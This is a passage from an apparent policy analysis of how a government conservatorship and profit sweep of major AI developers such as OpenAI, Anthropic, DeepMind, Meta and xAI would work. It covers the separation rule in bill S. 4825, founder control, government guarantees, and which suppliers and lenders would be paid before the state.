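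Tax authorities have the same difficulty when multinational companies move profits between countries. They usually estimate what two unrelated companies would have charged each other. Google publishes prices for outside customers who use Gemini, but Search uses the models on a scale that no outside customer matches, and research that might improve the next generation of products has no market price. A conservator could insist on a high price, and the Treasury would then collect part of what Google earns from advertising.

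### Separation under S. 4825

Senator Sanders's bill deals with this problem by splitting the company. The Federal Trade Commission would have to make each covered company separate its AI business from everything else within 90 days. According to the U.S. Senate text, the separated company could not share directors or officers with companies outside the AI industry, own shares in them, or enter joint ventures with them. The levy of half the shares would then apply only to the separated company.

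After a split, Search would have to buy its models from a company with a different board, and each side would have a reason to bargain. The AI company would have its own accounts, so an outsider could measure its surplus or loss. The bill contains no sweep, but the split would be its most useful provision for a government that wanted one.

Separating a company's AI business from its other businesses would be hard. The bill counts any data center above 20 megawatts with very dense server racks or liquid cooling as an AI business, regardless of what its computers do. Alphabet might have to hand over DeepMind and many of the data centers that run Search and YouTube, then rent the data centers back.

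Ninety days is also very short. The telephone company AT&T agreed to its breakup in January 1982 and completed it two years later. The bill is unclear about what happens if a company misses the deadline. One clause delays the tax until the separation is complete, while another imposes it from the deadline onward on the "separated entity", which may not exist yet. A large company could contest that contradiction in court for a long time.

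OpenAI and Anthropic have little other business to give up, but many of their owners have other businesses. If the bill's ban on owners with other businesses covers minority stakes, Microsoft would have 90 days to dispose of its $135 billion holding in OpenAI. The few buyers able to pay that much would know Microsoft had to sell. OpenAI's foundation would also lose its sole right to appoint directors, because the public fund would receive as many Class N shares as the foundation has.

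### Founder-controlled companies

Porcaro notes that Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta's stock but has 61 percent of the votes. A conservator would take control from Zuckerberg alone, while other shareholders, who never had control, would bear about 87 percent of the lost income. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, is similar. The Straits Times reports that the company's 2026 stock market listing concentrated power with Elon Musk.

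A sweep of Meta's profits would bring in a lot of money immediately, unlike one at OpenAI. Nearly all of it would come from advertising on Facebook and Instagram, so shareholders could reasonably ask what an order about AI had to do with those profits.

Founders with this much power can resist their other shareholders for years. Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue. Musk has a different kind of leverage because the government relies on SpaceX's rockets. During a public quarrel with President Trump in June 2025, he said SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, but withdrew the threat within hours. A conservator could take that decision away from him but could not easily replace SpaceX's engineers if they sided with him.

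One-person control could also make a government takeover easier. Consent was the simplest ground for the 2008 conservatorships, and at Meta a single shareholder could give it. At Anthropic, consent would require four of the seven founders or a majority of the board.

Under S. 4825, Zuckerberg could hold office at Meta's AI company or at its advertising business, but not both. If Meta's shareholders received shares in the AI company in the same proportions as they hold Meta's, his share of the votes there would fall from 61 percent to about 30 percent, because the public fund would own half of each class of shares.

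| Developer | Who loses control | Who loses income | Who would resist most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation | The foundation, Microsoft, SoftBank, staff and other investors | The foundation, perhaps with state attorneys general |
| Anthropic | The trust and the seven founders | Public shareholders, founders, staff, Google and Amazon | The founders and public shareholders |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's board and managers | Alphabet's shareholders | Alphabet, which supplies the computing |
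| Meta | Zuckerberg | Mostly shareholders without control | Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Musk | SpaceX's shareholders | Musk |

### What would give the state a claim

In 2008 the government got its claims on companies by rescuing them. The Treasury received senior preferred stock in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in return for promising to cover their losses. Patterson and Mallaby write in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* that the government also ended up with about 92 percent of AIG and 60 percent of General Motors, and had sold those shares by about 2013. No leading AI developer has needed a rescue, so the government has nothing similar to offer in return for a sweep.

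OpenAI briefly seemed to ask for government support in November 2025. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in an interview that the government could provide a "backstop" or guarantee to help finance data center chips. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered, "Exactly." After a public outcry, Sam Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees" for its data centers, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also ruled out a federal bailout.

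Senator Elizabeth Warren was not satisfied, and pointed out in a letter to Altman (Warren, 2026) that nine days before Friar's interview, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers. OpenAI had also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of power grid equipment. Altman's statement covered guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers, but an industry-wide program would help OpenAI too. Warren's last question was whether the company would share any gains from government support with the public.

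If OpenAI agreed to that in a contract, the government would have a claim like the one it got in 2008. Without such a contract, most kinds of support give the government very little in return. A tax credit, for example, gives it no claim on later profits. At 35 percent, $100 billion of eligible spending would earn a $35 billion credit, about four times what the government paid for its stake in Intel.

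A loan guarantee is valuable because it lowers the borrower's interest rate. thezvi puts the yield on Anthropic's junior debt, which ranks behind its other debt, at about 8.5 percent. If a guarantee cut the rate on $100 billion of this debt to an assumed 5 percent, the borrower would save $3.5 billion a year. The state could fairly charge most of that as a fee, since it would be taking on the risk that lenders had charged for. If the borrower defaulted and the state paid the lenders, it would normally take over their claim for the amount it paid. It would have no right to all future profits unless it had negotiated one beforehand, and taking all profits would be an extremely high price for a guarantee that the company turned out not to need.

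The government might also rescue one of the developer's partners instead of the developer. Warren cites a report that OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for it, and names CoreWeave and Oracle among the partners whose finances had weakened. If OpenAI stopped paying them, these companies could run into financial trouble before OpenAI did. A government that rescued CoreWeave would gain a claim on CoreWeave's profits but not on OpenAI's, which would still belong to OpenAI's owners.

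Warren's letter cites forecasts that OpenAI would bring in $30 billion in revenue in 2026 and lose $40 billion in 2027. By late 2026, its sales were well above that year's forecast, but it was already losing money faster than forecast for 2027. At that rate, the money on its balance sheet would last about three years.

Mallaby suspects that OpenAI's offer of a 5 percent stake was meant to suggest that the government would keep the company in business. He cites a newspaper report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had urged other technology companies to buy from Intel after the government became a shareholder. Warren similarly worries, according to Quartz, that a government with shares in an AI company will have a strong incentive to rescue it.

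A 5 percent stake alone would give the government little incentive to rescue OpenAI. If the company needed $100 billion to survive, it would not make sense for the government to spend that much to protect shares worth $42.6 billion at their peak. Mallaby doubts that OpenAI's disappearance would matter much, since the country has several leading labs. Its suppliers' debts are a more likely reason for a rescue, because the suppliers' failure could hurt banks and investors across the economy.

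### Who gets paid before the state

A sweep collects what is left after a company has paid its suppliers, staff, partners and lenders. In this hypothetical example, a developer owes a partner 20 percent of its revenue and has committed to buying a fixed amount of computing.

| | Revenue of 100 | Revenue of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's share of revenue | 20 | 18 |
| Computing | 55 | 55 |
| Staff and other costs | 15 | 15 |
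| Interest | 6 | 6 |
| Left over | 4 | −4 |

If revenue falls 10 percent, the state collects nothing. Everyone ahead of the state in the table is still entitled to payment, and among them only the partner receives less.

OpenAI has a partner of this kind in Microsoft. It pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue from product sales, including sales through rival cloud companies, according to The Irish Times. Microsoft (2026) says that these payments continue through 2030, subject to a total cap. Outlook Business' *OpenAI-Microsoft Deal Gets $38 Bn Revenue Cap Amid IPO Talks* reports that the cap is $38 billion. If product sales were $50 billion a year, Microsoft would receive $10 billion, while a sweep would collect nothing from OpenAI's operations.

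Microsoft also earns money as a supplier. In the year to June 2026, it recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share (Prior, 2026). That was about twice the $11.9 billion it had invested in OpenAI since 2019 (Lu, 2026, citing the same filing). Not all of this revenue is profit, but because of it, a sweep would hurt Microsoft much less than it would hurt an investor who owned only shares.

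A supplier that is also a shareholder would even have a reason to raise its prices. Suppose Amazon charged Anthropic $1 billion more for computing in a year when Anthropic had a surplus to sweep. The state would collect $1 billion less, and Anthropic's other shareholders would lose nothing, because the state would have taken the money anyway. Only the conservator would have a reason to object, and it would need to understand cloud pricing well enough to do so.

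New investors could also get paid before the state. In late 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would have turned the money into debt if OpenAI had not converted to a more ordinary company, according to Business Standard. Investors who feared a sweep could ask for a similar clause that took effect when the government appointed a conservator. They would then become lenders, entitled to repayment before the state took any surplus. A conservatorship law could cancel such clauses, but investors who expected that would charge more or stay away.

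### Suppliers who can say no

Suppliers often let large customers pay later, but they would be less willing to do so for a customer with a small reserve. OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June 2026, or about three months of payments at that year's average rate. If Microsoft responded to a sweep by demanding payment on delivery, OpenAI would have to find that $6 billion quickly, which is twice the reserve in the imagined order.

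A temporary ban on ending contracts, like the 45-day one in FHFA's statute, would keep existing computing available but would not oblige anyone to sell more. Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing at short notice in a single quarter of 2026, and a supplier worried about being paid could refuse another such request.

Some suppliers are also competitors. Google and SpaceX sell computing to Anthropic and build rival models, and Lu reports that Amazon and Microsoft are developing their own. Any of them might welcome a computing shortage at a developer under conservatorship, but their shareholdings give them a reason to keep it running. Amazon's second-quarter profit in 2026 included $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mostly from its investment in Anthropic, so Amazon would lose heavily if Anthropic failed.

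Long contracts bind suppliers as well as customers. Anthropic has agreed to pay Microsoft $31 billion for computing capacity whether or not it uses it, in addition to its larger commitments to Google and Amazon. A conservator who wanted to stop training new models would meet little resistance from those suppliers, because they would be paid either way. Canceling the contracts would save the developer money but shift the loss to companies that had borrowed to build the data centers.

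Partners can also limit a conservator's control over models. Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. If a conservator withdrew a model that Microsoft already had, Microsoft might go on selling it. American bankruptcy law lets the holder of such a license keep using the technology even if the bankrupt company cancels the agreement. A conservatorship law aimed at dangerous models would need to limit that right.

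### When shareholders or a parent pay

A developer with plenty of investors' money, such as Anthropic, can pay for a long pause itself. The sweep in the imagined order would take most of that money, so a conservator who wanted to delay a model would have to ask the government to return some of it.

A developer that relies on a parent company can lose its funding suddenly. Alphabet pays for DeepMind's research because it expects to use the results. If the state took DeepMind's surplus and a conservator chose its projects, Alphabet would have little reason to go on paying, just as Jingye lost interest in paying for British Steel. The government could order the parent to continue, but forcing one company to fund another's conservatorship would bring more lawsuits.

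Separating DeepMind from Alphabet would not solve this. DeepMind would have its own accounts but no wealthy parent company. It could still borrow from Alphabet or sell shares to other investors, though the matching rule in S. 4825 would make selling shares expensive.

### Ownership and funding combined

The table applies the imagined order to each combination of ownership and funding, and every entry is an inference. Company names show which combinations fit developers today. A developer can appear twice because many rely on both investors and long computing contracts.

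| Who controls the developer | The state has rescued it | Shareholders' money | Heavy debt or computing commitments | A parent or another business pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A charity | The state has a claim; the charity may accept a loss to avoid a bigger one | OpenAI: the sweep takes investors' capital, and state attorneys general may object | OpenAI: suppliers and Microsoft's revenue share come first, and the state probably has to pay in | No current example |
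| A trust and founders, with listed shares | The state has a claim; public shareholders may sue over its size | Anthropic: control is easy to separate from income, but the sweep removes the money for a pause | Anthropic: a small fall in revenue could wipe out the surplus | No current example |
| A larger company | The state needs separate accounts before it can set a fair claim | Possible only after a split | After a split, lenders want security or a guarantee | Google DeepMind: internal prices decide the surplus, and the parent can stop paying |
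| One founder | The founder can agree to terms alone | Other shareholders bear most of the loss | Lenders come first, and the founder may prefer bankruptcy court to a conservator | Meta and xAI: the sweep reaches advertising or rocket income unless the AI business is separate |
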